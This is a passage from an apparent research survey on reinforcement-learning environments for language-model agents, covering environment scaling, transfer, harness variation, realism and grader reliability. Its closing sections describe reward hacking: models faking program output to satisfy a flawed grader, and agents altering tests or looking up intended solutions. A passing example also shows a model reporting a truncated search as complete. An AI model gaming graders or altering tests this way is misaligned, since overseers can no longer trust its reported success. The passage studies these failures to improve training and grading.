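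Combining existing environments also produces new ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) connects two environments whenever the output of one can serve as the input of the other. Solving the combined problem takes both skills in sequence, and the result can be chained further. Training on combinations of 50 environments did at least as well as training directly on 300. Chains of moderate length worked best, probably because length also controls difficulty.

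This complicates the case for counting environments. If every pair among the 50 environments were compatible, there would be 2,500 ordered pairs, including pairs of an environment with itself, and longer chains would add more. Someone could describe the training set as 50 environments or as thousands. The 300 separate environments contained more distinct skills, but the model apparently learned as much from combining fewer skills.

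### Agents that use tools

The experiments described so far use problems that a model answers in a single response. Agents have to act over many steps, and a new environment may have unfamiliar tools as well as new goals. Several 2026 studies have varied the number of environments for agents. The results are mostly positive, but the gains shrink as the collections grow.

*Agent-World* (2026) covers the widest range of training environment counts: 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978. Across that range, the average score over four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest improvements came between 10 and 500 environments. The score rose from 7% to 47% on a web-search test and from 4.8% to 19.9% on a test of database work. Scores kept rising beyond 500 environments, but each addition helped less. The paper attributes this to early environments filling large gaps in what the model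 has practised and later ones mostly making it more reliable.

The rise from 18.4% to 38.5% overstates the effect of the number of environments, because the 18.4% comes from a model with no training in these environments. Training on any reasonable set of tool-using tasks would have produced some of the gain. Comparing 100 environments with 1,000 is more useful than comparing either with zero, but it isolates the effect of number only if the models had equal amounts of training.

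*EnvScaler* (2026) has the same difficulty. Its scores rise fastest between 0 and 20 environments, then more slowly. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded rollouts, rather than reinforcement learning. The smaller sets of environments were subsets of a single collection of recordings, so a model trained on fewer environments probably also saw fewer examples.

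*EnvFactory* (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and 85 tool-use environments, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. All three models improved with each increase in environments. The paper describes diminishing returns, because the models gained more from the step from 50 to 75 than from the step from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we'd expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were worth the same. The range is too narrow to show much about how the benefit of adding environments changes as their number grows.

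*CompoWorld* (2026) combines simulated services to make up to 3,000 environments, and uses a larger Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. This is an efficient way to get variety, but every training example comes from a different combination, so the number of environments and the number of examples rise together, from 100 to 3,000. The results can show whether the method works, but not whether 3,000 examples from 3,000 environments are better than 3,000 examples from 100 environments.

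None of these agent studies separates the effect of the number of environments from the effect of data as cleanly as *RLVE* does. They all show large early gains and smaller later ones, a pattern that is plausible and useful to a developer deciding how many environments to build. But I would give them less weight than the puzzle experiments as evidence that the number of environments matters at fixed compute.

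*EnvHarness* (2026) keeps the number of environments equal and shows that the choice of environments still matters. It compares ordinary software-repair environments with ones designed around the model's current weaknesses. The model's weights stay fixed. Instead of training the model, researchers extract two or three short written lessons from its attempts at each batch of 50 environments, then supply the relevant ones when it works on new problems. Across four models, lessons from the targeted environments led to success rates 2.7 to 3.7 points higher than lessons from the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning might respond differently, but the result fits the earlier finding that tasks are most useful when their difficulty suits the model.

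### Equal steps and equal compute

Even the best of these experiments hold compute only approximately fixed. Zeng and colleagues used identical training settings for every set of environments, so each weight update used 2,048 rollouts (128 problems with 16 rollouts each). But the length of the rollouts could vary, up to 24,576 tokens for the smaller models. If responses averaged 12,000 tokens on one set and 4,000 on another, training on the first would use about three times as much compute over the same number of steps.

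Discarded rollouts add to the uncertainty. The training program runs 384 problems at a time and keeps those with mixed results until it has 128. If at least a third of the problems give mixed results, one round is enough. If only a sixth do, the program needs about two rounds and generates twice as many rollouts for a single update. A set of environments better suited to the model can therefore use less compute per update.

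These differences could favour either side. If long multiplications produced longer responses than a mixture of puzzles, the smallest set used more compute and still did worse. If the mixture produced longer responses, some of its advantage came from extra compute. Reporting the total tokens generated and trained on for each set would settle this. The coding experiment has a similar limitation because it fixes the number of problems rather than the number of operations. Predicting a function's output may take more or fewer tokens than writing a function.

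Only a large difference in compute could fully explain the results, though. The larger environment sets gave better results for four models with quite different training histories. For ProRL, more compute on old tasks was a poor substitute for new ones, since 3,600 extra GPU-hours on the old tasks had added only half a point.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the effect is as strong for frontier models. The models in the nested-set experiment had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and those in the four-environment coding comparison had 8 billion. A frontier model has already trained on far more kinds of problems in pretraining and earlier reinforcement learning, so another 200 puzzles might teach it little. But it might also be better at learning general methods from varied practice, which would make the effect stronger. There is little direct evidence for either possibility.

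Most of the well-controlled results also come from puzzles and short coding problems, where a program can generate as many variations as needed and check the answers easily. Extending the method to realistic work takes more effort. Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE* adapts it to shopping assistants, with graders that check whether the products meet the customer's requirements, whether the cart is correct and whether a return refers to the right item. Researchers could use environments like these to repeat the nested-set experiment on longer jobs, counting tokens as well as steps.

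## Which kinds of variety carry over to unfamiliar environments

In the puzzle experiments, the held-out environments looked much like the training ones. A deployed agent may face bigger changes, such as tools with different names, rules it has never seen or another company's harness. How well training prepares it for these changes probably depends on what varied during training. Researchers use "diversity" to mean at least four different things.

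### Four meanings of diversity

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between more rollouts, more tasks and more environments, all of which other authors have called "environment scaling". *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies the harness and keeps the tasks and environments fixed.

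| What varies | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Tasks, environment, harness | 64 attempts at one bug instead of 8 |
| Tasks | Environment, harness | More bugs to fix with the same tools |
| Environments | Sometimes nothing | A shop, a spreadsheet and a grid puzzle |
| Harnesses | Tasks, environment | The same job with renamed tools |

Zhang and colleagues treat an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run. Like Barber and Denain, they include the available actions and their effects, but they add what the agent sees and the feedback it gets. Giving the agent a new errand in the same online shop therefore changes only the task, but a shop with different buttons is a new environment.

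Two programs can have different code but look identical to an agent, so Zhang and colleagues also define a distance between environments E and E′:

d(E, E′) = max over test agents π of D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

Here z is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D measures how much two probability distributions differ. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, or least upper bound.) If the distance is zero, none of the test agents can tell the environments apart, so counting them as two adds no variety.

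By this standard, many of the environments developers count are different tasks within the same environment. A thousand code repositories that an agent explores with the same three tools would arguably be one environment. So would the 400 puzzles in *RLVE*, since the model always submits one text answer and gets a score. The *RLVE* results still show that variety helps, but that variety is more in the problems than in the rules and tools. Zhang and colleagues do count *EnvScaler* as producing new environments, because it builds reusable sets of tools.

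Zhang and colleagues argue that only varied rules can train an agent to adapt when the rules change. Their position paper includes no experiments on the question. They concede that if an agent will always work in the same software, adding tasks in that software may bring most of the practical benefit.

### From one environment to another

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer directly, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and five text-based environments. The agent shops in a simulated online store in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid and handles objects in BabyAI.

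Within a single environment, skills transferred well between easy and hard tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 17% of the hard WebShop tasks before training, 78% after training only on easy tasks, and 81% after training on hard ones. Training on easy tasks first and then hard ones often worked best, and raised the same model's score on hard TextCraft tasks from 16% to 64%.

Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after training in each environment, with the training environment in bold.

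| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
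| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 51 and 3.3.

Some of the individual effects behind these averages are large. Practice on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. Xi and colleagues found that the untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Practice on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by 18 points, which they attribute to the model learning to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for why the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15 to 28 after the same training.

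Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. After training in the second environment, its score in the first fell by only 2 points on average. The largest drop was 9 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

They conclude that training in sequence matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone, but their detailed results are a little less favourable. Training in sequence gave a higher final score in the second environment in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and the score was 2.3 points lower on average. Adding a second environment also improved transfer only slightly. The average gain in environments the model had never practised was 3.8 points after two environments, compared with 3.4 after one.

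The order of training environments affected performance in unfamiliar ones. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 16 points higher than the reverse order. When Xi and colleagues used all five environments, training on them in sequence gave about the same final performance as mixing them, so a developer could add environments as they become available. But even five environments are few compared with the hundreds in *Agent-World*, and transfer could improve with a larger collection.

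### Rich observations and long plans

The choice of training environments may matter as much as how many there are. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in one environment at a time and tested it in others. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a text simulation of a science laboratory).

Liu and colleagues began with two versions of the model. One had already done 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, and the other had undergone supervised fine-tuning on recorded rollouts from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. When they trained the fine-tuned version further in any one environment, its success rate fell in all three of the others. Xi and colleagues' study found small gains, but Liu and colleagues' starting models had already been trained in some of the test environments and so had more performance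 to lose. Liu and colleagues were therefore looking for the training environments that reduced success elsewhere the least.

They identified two properties that seemed to matter:

- **State information richness** is how much information the agent has to read to find what it needs. They measured it by the average number of characters in the description of the environment's state.
- **Planning complexity** is how difficult it is to put together a long sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They measured it by the average length of 128 rollouts, counting each failure as 50 steps, the maximum.

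To compare environments, they ranked the trained models in each unfamiliar environment and added up the ranks. The best possible total for the fine-tuned version is 3.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two best environments scored fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needed less planning and ALFWorld had less to read. Realism didn't explain the ranking. ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory work far more than Sokoban does, but the model scored higher on SciWorld after training on Sokoban (13%) than after training on ALFWorld (10%).

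Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The planning measure also mixes the length of a task with how often this particular model fails at it. The researchers did rule out the possibility that Sokoban did less damage only because the model had learned less from it. Doubling the length of Sokoban training raised the gain on Sokoban from 36 to 68 points without changing Sokoban's place in the ranking.

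They then tested the effect of richness by adding short pieces of irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of the training rollouts, such as a remark that the wall was blue or that a monitor was showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Too little text had no noticeable effect and too much made the tasks hard to learn, so they recommend increasing the amount until performance in the training environment starts to drop.

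The extra text raised the combined success rate in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, by a relative 6% to 33%. (For the version that started with WebShop practice, the paper reports larger percentages than its success rates imply.) After training on ALFWorld, this version scored 24% on WebShop with the extra text and 15% without it, although the extra text lowered its Sokoban score from 14% to 11%. It had scored 34% on WebShop before any ALFWorld training, so the extra text prevented less than half of the loss. These comparisons are better evidence than the ranking because only the text changed, but they support only the effect of richness, since the study did not vary planning complexity within an environment.

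The starting model also made a large difference. After training on Sokoban, the version without fine-tuning lost 56% of its WebShop success rate, while the fine-tuned version lost only 11%. But after training on WebShop, the fine-tuned version lost 36% of its score on Sokoban, which its fine-tuning data didn't include, while the version without fine-tuning kept its score. Earlier fine-tuning seems to protect the skills it covers but make others easier to lose.

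Liu and colleagues also tried training without explicit reasoning, so that the model gave its actions directly. The fine-tuned version then learned Sokoban much better, gaining 61 points instead of 36. But it did worse in every unfamiliar environment, scoring 9% instead of 20% on ALFWorld and 26% instead of 34% on WebShop. After training on ALFWorld without reasoning, it scored just 1% on WebShop, compared with 31% with reasoning. There was one exception among the seven comparisons. For the version with earlier WebShop practice, more training on WebShop without reasoning raised its Sokoban score by 5 points and lowered its ALFWorld score by less than 3. Still, a developer who looked only at scores in the training environment could easily choose the setting that transfers worse.

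### Changing only the harness

Adding irrelevant text changes what the agent sees but not what it has to do. Bai and colleagues extend this idea to the whole harness. They divide it into five parts and create three versions of each:

- **System prompt:** the same standing instructions, written directly, set inside a fictional product or told as a role-playing story.
- **Tools:** the original names, similar names or meaningless ones. The last two versions also include fake tools that do nothing.
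- **Observations:** the raw output of each tool, or the output with extra text around it.
- **Context management:** how much of the earlier record the model keeps, and in what form.
- **Workflow:** the procedure that the model has to follow.

Five parts with three versions each give 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appears equally often. Any two parts have nine such pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A theorem about balanced designs also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18, with each pair appearing twice.

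Bai and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 13,500 general computer tasks for 300 steps, using either GRPO or an older algorithm, PPO. The models attempted each task under two similar harnesses in successive steps. They were then tested with 18 new harnesses from the same set of 243 combinations, and with Claude Code, which was not used in training. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks.

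| Model and algorithm | New combinations: trained on 1 harness | New combinations: trained on 18 | Claude Code: trained on 1 harness | Claude Code: trained on 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GRPO | 31.1 | 40.9 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, PPO | 35.1 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.1 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| 30 billion parameters, PPO | 36.3 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

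Claude Code is a more demanding test than the new combinations, which consist entirely of parts the models had already practised with. The smaller model scored 24.5 in Claude Code before training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO in one harness added 4 points, while training on the same tasks across 18 harnesses added nearly 13.

Much of what a model learns in one harness appears to be tied to that harness. On one benchmark, the larger model trained with GRPO in a single harness scored 59.8 in that harness but only 48.1 in the new combinations. After training on 18 harnesses, it scored 59.6 in the original harness and 58.6 in the new combinations.

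Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on the balanced set of 18 with the same budget, even though the 243 included the ones in the test. That budget, 16 tasks per step for 300 steps, may have been too small to benefit from 243 harnesses. A random set of 18 also did worse than the balanced set, by about 5 points on each of two benchmarks with the new combinations. On one of those benchmarks, three well-chosen harnesses did about as well as 18 random ones.

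### Thousands of small toolsets

Xi and colleagues varied the rules of the environment across a handful of cases. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) varied them across about 13,000. Each environment is built from a programming problem and its solution, with a language model turning parts of the solution into tools. In one, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list it can't see. One tool gives the list's length and the target, another looks up a single position, and a third submits the answer. The agent therefore has to carry out the search itself, one call at a time.

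The environments have 6.5 tools on average, and a typical solution takes 44 steps. Du and colleagues check that each environment is solvable by having a language model write ten programs that use the tools. They keep the environment if at least one program passes every test. They also drop tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model solves more than a quarter of the time, which leaves about 80,000 tasks.

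They then tested the trained models on six benchmarks unrelated to these puzzles. The table shows three of them and the average for all six. In τ-bench, the agent uses tools to serve simulated airline or retail customers. QwQ-32B already produced long reasoning before this training.

| Model | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail | ALFWorld | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 17.3 | 4.5 → 7.6 | 43.6 → 51.3 | 24.2 → 27.0 |
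| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6 → 21.3 | 32.0 → 39.2 | 59.2 → 72.8 | 35.9 → 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.8 → 31.2 | 41.4 → 54.4 | 66.8 → 80.8 | 42.3 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.2 → 31.2 | 49.2 → 57.0 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 46.2 → 50.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6 → 43.2 | 37.7 → 43.0 | 62.4 → 64.4 | 54.2 → 56.6 |

The ALFWorld results allow a rough comparison with Xi and colleagues, who also used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In their study, training in one of the other four environments changed the model's ALFWorld score by −10 to +5 points. Training in CodeGym raised the score by 8 points. The two studies ran ALFWorld differently, and Du and colleagues used only 50 of its problems, so the gap could partly be noise. Still, it fits the idea that training with many different toolsets teaches something more general than training with one.

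Du and colleagues didn't train on fewer environments for comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of variety from that of long tasks or careful filtering. Filtering clearly helped, since the 32-billion-parameter model's average rose by 7.3 points with it and only 3.9 without it.

Du and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 correct solutions generated from the programs lowered its average on the six benchmarks by 1 point. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 successful rollouts from a stronger model raised the average by 5.6 points, about three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning. They treat the comparison as evidence for learning by trial and error, but reinforcement learning used about 400,000 rollouts (4,096 per step for around 100 steps). The gain from the stronger model's rollouts also suggests that good examples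 from these environments carry over fairly well.

### Teaching skills one at a time

If training in an environment mostly improves performance in that environment, developers may have to build one for every skill they want. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) saw companies' building of environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel as a sign that human-level AI was not close. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, he argued, this training would soon be pointless, and if they weren't, artificial general intelligence wasn't imminent.

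Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that this overlooks why human workers are valuable. They don't need someone to build a new training process for each laboratory's slides or each new small task.

Patel considered two replies. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers but argued that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge. The second is that environments only need to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn better. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could solve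 that problem, and pointed out that such a researcher wouldn't need to be trained to make consultants' slides.

The transfer experiments give Patel's premise some support. Xi and colleagues' larger model gained 12 times as much in the environment it practised in as in the others, and adding a second environment barely changed that. Liu and colleagues mostly found losses. But environments can also teach skills they weren't built for. Practice with search engines made a model better at shopping, and programming puzzles made several models better at customer service and household chores. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that some of the narrowness comes from how developers train, since varying the harness removed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses. These were all fairly small models. Larger ones may transfer more, although in CodeGym the largest model gained less than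 the 32-billion-parameter one.

The experiments also measure only how well a model does in a new environment straight away, whereas Patel is asking for the kind of improvement a new employee makes over weeks. Zhang and colleagues propose a closer measure, the average result in new environments after a set number of rounds of adaptation. The nearest evidence comes from Xi and colleagues, who trained models in one environment and then another, and found that the earlier training didn't generally improve the final score in the second. The models might still have learned the second environment faster, since final scores don't measure learning speed.

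Patel has since changed the forecast but mostly kept the same view of how models learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The main reasons for the change are AI's rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that it is already speeding up AI research, not better transfer between environments.

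Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still described GPT-6 as "narrow intelligence" that could solve famous mathematical problems but couldn't work as a video editor. But Patel's answer to the argument about the automated researcher had changed. AI research has many measurable goals, such as predicting unseen text accurately, so Patel now thinks narrow skill at research could be enough to produce more general systems. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning vague aims into goals a model can't game, which takes data and environments. Patel replied that general measures of progress already exist, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. If Patel is right, developers could build general systems without environments for every job, but they would still need good environments for AI research.

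## Realism and reliable grading

People who build environments often mean realism when they talk about quality. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, calls this fidelity, meaning that an environment should work and behave like the setting the agent is meant for. In practice this takes working software, plausible data, tasks that resemble real jobs, long sequences of steps, and a grader that accepts good work and rejects bad. An environment can easily have some of these and lack others. For example, a website may look exactly like a shop but have a checkout button that does nothing.

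One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most people have a language model write their copies of websites with little checking, and that many of the results are too buggy to be useful. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks on 500 websites generated by a language model could be completed. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%.

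Every rollout on an impossible task scores zero, however well the agent does. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained agents with fewer than 10 million parameters, which succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on unfamiliar generated websites. The figure fell to 38.5% when the researchers left out the check that each task was possible. These agents are far smaller than frontier models, but a larger model would also waste rollouts on impossible tasks.

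### A simulated computer shop

The best-known case for realism is Corecraft, which Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. It simulates the customer-support department of an invented online shop for computer parts. The database holds more than 2,500 records of 14 types, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them. Like real business data, the records have flaws such as missing entries and conflicting timestamps. A search returns at most ten results and doesn't warn the agent when there are more. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. It received ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

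Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each one, listing the specific things a good answer must contain. A language model grades the agent's final answer against the rubric. During training, the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. In testing, the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters (32 billion of them active), for a single pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, or by about 17 tasks. It also improved on outside benchmarks:

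| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Single calls to a tool | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long jobs across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The held-out tasks used the same simulated company, database and tools, so some of the gain on them could come from learning Corecraft's quirks or what its grader tends to accept. The outside benchmarks are better evidence, and Toolathlon is the most informative because its tasks include marking coursework and managing server clusters, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The share of Toolathlon tasks that the model solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, so it also became more reliable.

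All six authors work at Surge AI, a data company that, according to Barber and Denain, also sells environments. The company so has a commercial interest in showing that carefully built environments are worth paying for. In an abstract for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Mehta (2026) attributes the outside gains to varied and difficult tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows. The full paper says only that these properties are consistent with the gains. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because the team did not train a model on a simpler version of Corecraft. The paper lists that comparison as future work.

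Less realistic training has produced gains of a similar size. Training on CodeGym, the collection of toolsets made from programming puzzles, raised five models' scores by 3 to 13 points on the retail part of τ-bench, an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark. The models and the versions of the benchmark differ, so this doesn't show that puzzles are as good as Corecraft. But a 7-point gain in simulated customer service doesn't necessarily require practice in a realistic shop.

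### Partial credit for office work

Realistic tasks are often so long that a model almost never completes one, and a pass-or-fail grader then gives it nothing to learn from. This problem arose in a second Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), which used 363 training tasks modelled on those in Toolathlon. The training tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and file systems, and a successful rollout typically takes 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. All four authors work at Surge AI, which built the environments.

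The base model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts. For a smaller Qwen model, the figure was 2.4%, according to Surge AI's first account of the project. The graders check each requirement separately, so the team switched to partial credit, under which a rollout that meets 8 of 10 requirements earns 0.8. With partial credit, the larger model earned some reward on 82.7% of the tasks.

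Surge AI first attributed that increase to partial credit alone, but according to the later paper, the reward also included points for effort. Any rollout that met fewer than half of the requirements received a minimum reward, made up of 0.05 for each tool call (up to six), 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. If two rollouts each make six calls and finish normally, but one meets none of ten requirements and the other meets three, both receive 0.35 (or 0.40 if they used enough tools), so the update can't favour the better one. The 82.7% figure therefore overstates how many tasks gave useful feedback.

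The website experiment tests partial credit more cleanly. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that, on the same repaired websites, agents rewarded for verified progress succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for agents rewarded mainly for finishing.

Partial credit also creates new ways for a model to earn reward without finishing the task. An earlier version of Surge AI's training program rewarded partial rollouts, but the team abandoned it because the model learned to produce beginnings that earned high rewards instead of complete work.

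The final version began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 high-scoring rollouts from a stronger open model, Kimi K2.6, followed by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The trained model improved on the held-out tasks and on five outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% |
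| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The Toolathlon gain is the largest of the five but probably not the best evidence of transfer, because the training environments reused some of that benchmark's tools and the team considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the base model and its teacher. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, is more impressive because none of the training tasks involved software engineering. On 731 of its tasks, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of rollouts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

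Surge AI argues that the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and keeping the original goal in view while fixing a smaller problem. Its task writers aimed for jobs with many nested subtasks, evidence spread across several sources, requirements that affect one another and late steps that depend on early ones. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that realistic work matters partly because of its structure. But the team ran the full training only once, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitating Kimi K2.6, which may have supplied some of these habits.

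### What a faulty grader teaches

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality in an environment. The training program receives only the score, not the task author's intent, so it reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a difficult task. Five solve it, five trick the grader into accepting work that doesn't solve it, and 90 fail. All ten accepted attempts get the same positive value, so half of the reinforcement goes to the trick. If the trick is easier to repeat than the solution, its share will grow. Once 30% of attempts use the trick and 10% solve the task, three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to the trick, and the training score is 40% although the true success rate is 10%.

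Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to grading errors. The table shows the effect of a grader that accepts every correct rollout and 5% of incorrect ones.

| True success rate | Share of accepted rollouts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 2% | 71% |

Some buyers ask for tasks with a minimum success rate close to 2%, so a grader that seems accurate on easy tasks can be wrong about most of the successes it reports on the tasks these buyers most want.

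The damage depends on whether the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader error, explain the random case with a quantity called J:

J = (share of correct rollouts accepted) − (share of incorrect rollouts accepted)

For the grader in the table, J is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If its mistakes are random, the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect rollouts is 95% of what a perfect grader would give, and training slows only slightly. Any particular wrong approach is accepted once in 20 tries, so the updates still discourage it on average. But if the accepted 5% of incorrect rollouts all share a trick that works every time, the same error rate can ruin training, because the updates encourage the trick as strongly as a real solution.

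According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), more compute won't help when J is zero or negative. At zero, the rewards contain no information about which rollouts are correct, and below zero they favor incorrect ones. The paper also found that wrongly accepting bad work usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting good work, even at the same J.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and learnable errors by training models on sums with decimal numbers and adding faults to a perfect grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off at 64%, against 86% with a perfect grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a program and then invent its output, which earned full reward and replaced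 its earlier arithmetic. This fault let through very few wrong answers at the start of training, so measuring the grader's error rate in advance would not have revealed the danger.

### How often graders fail

Ordinary graders make many mistakes, though the type varies. In the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected, programs that check mathematical answers rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected 7–14% of correct ones, often because of formatting. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting incorrect code. An automated attacker found known-incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% of those from R2E-Gym, the collection used to train DeepSWE-Preview. These two percentages measure the share of tasks that are vulnerable, not how often a model exploits them during training.

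One language model used as a grader accepted 34% of incorrect answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16% of correct ones. Corecraft also uses a language model as a grader. Its grading criteria are narrow and factual, which should reduce such errors, but Mehta and colleagues don't report an error rate.

Exploitation also occurs in real training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents in which, before the developers added defences, agents looked up information about the intended solution or altered the tests. Each of these shortcuts occurred at a rate of about 2% to 20%. In another 2.5% of cases, the grader applied the correct repair, so the agent could earn the reward without doing anything. These rates are comparable to the 5% in the worked example, and some are much higher.

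Other faults are harmless-looking mistakes in the task. *ProbeAgent* (2026) checked 20 environments by hand and found a wrong expected answer in one. Six of the 20 had either a wrong expected answer or an unclear format requirement. Because the sample is so small, the true share of environments with either fault could be from about 15% to 50%.

Finding these problems takes continuous work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its 147 training environments every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts each time. It looked for large groups of rollouts with identical scores, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning some reward. It also inspected the work in the three best rollouts from each environment. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one case, securing the graders of tool-using agents cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. The *Reward Hacking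 Benchmark* (2026) describes its own fixes as straightforward but rare in public benchmarks.

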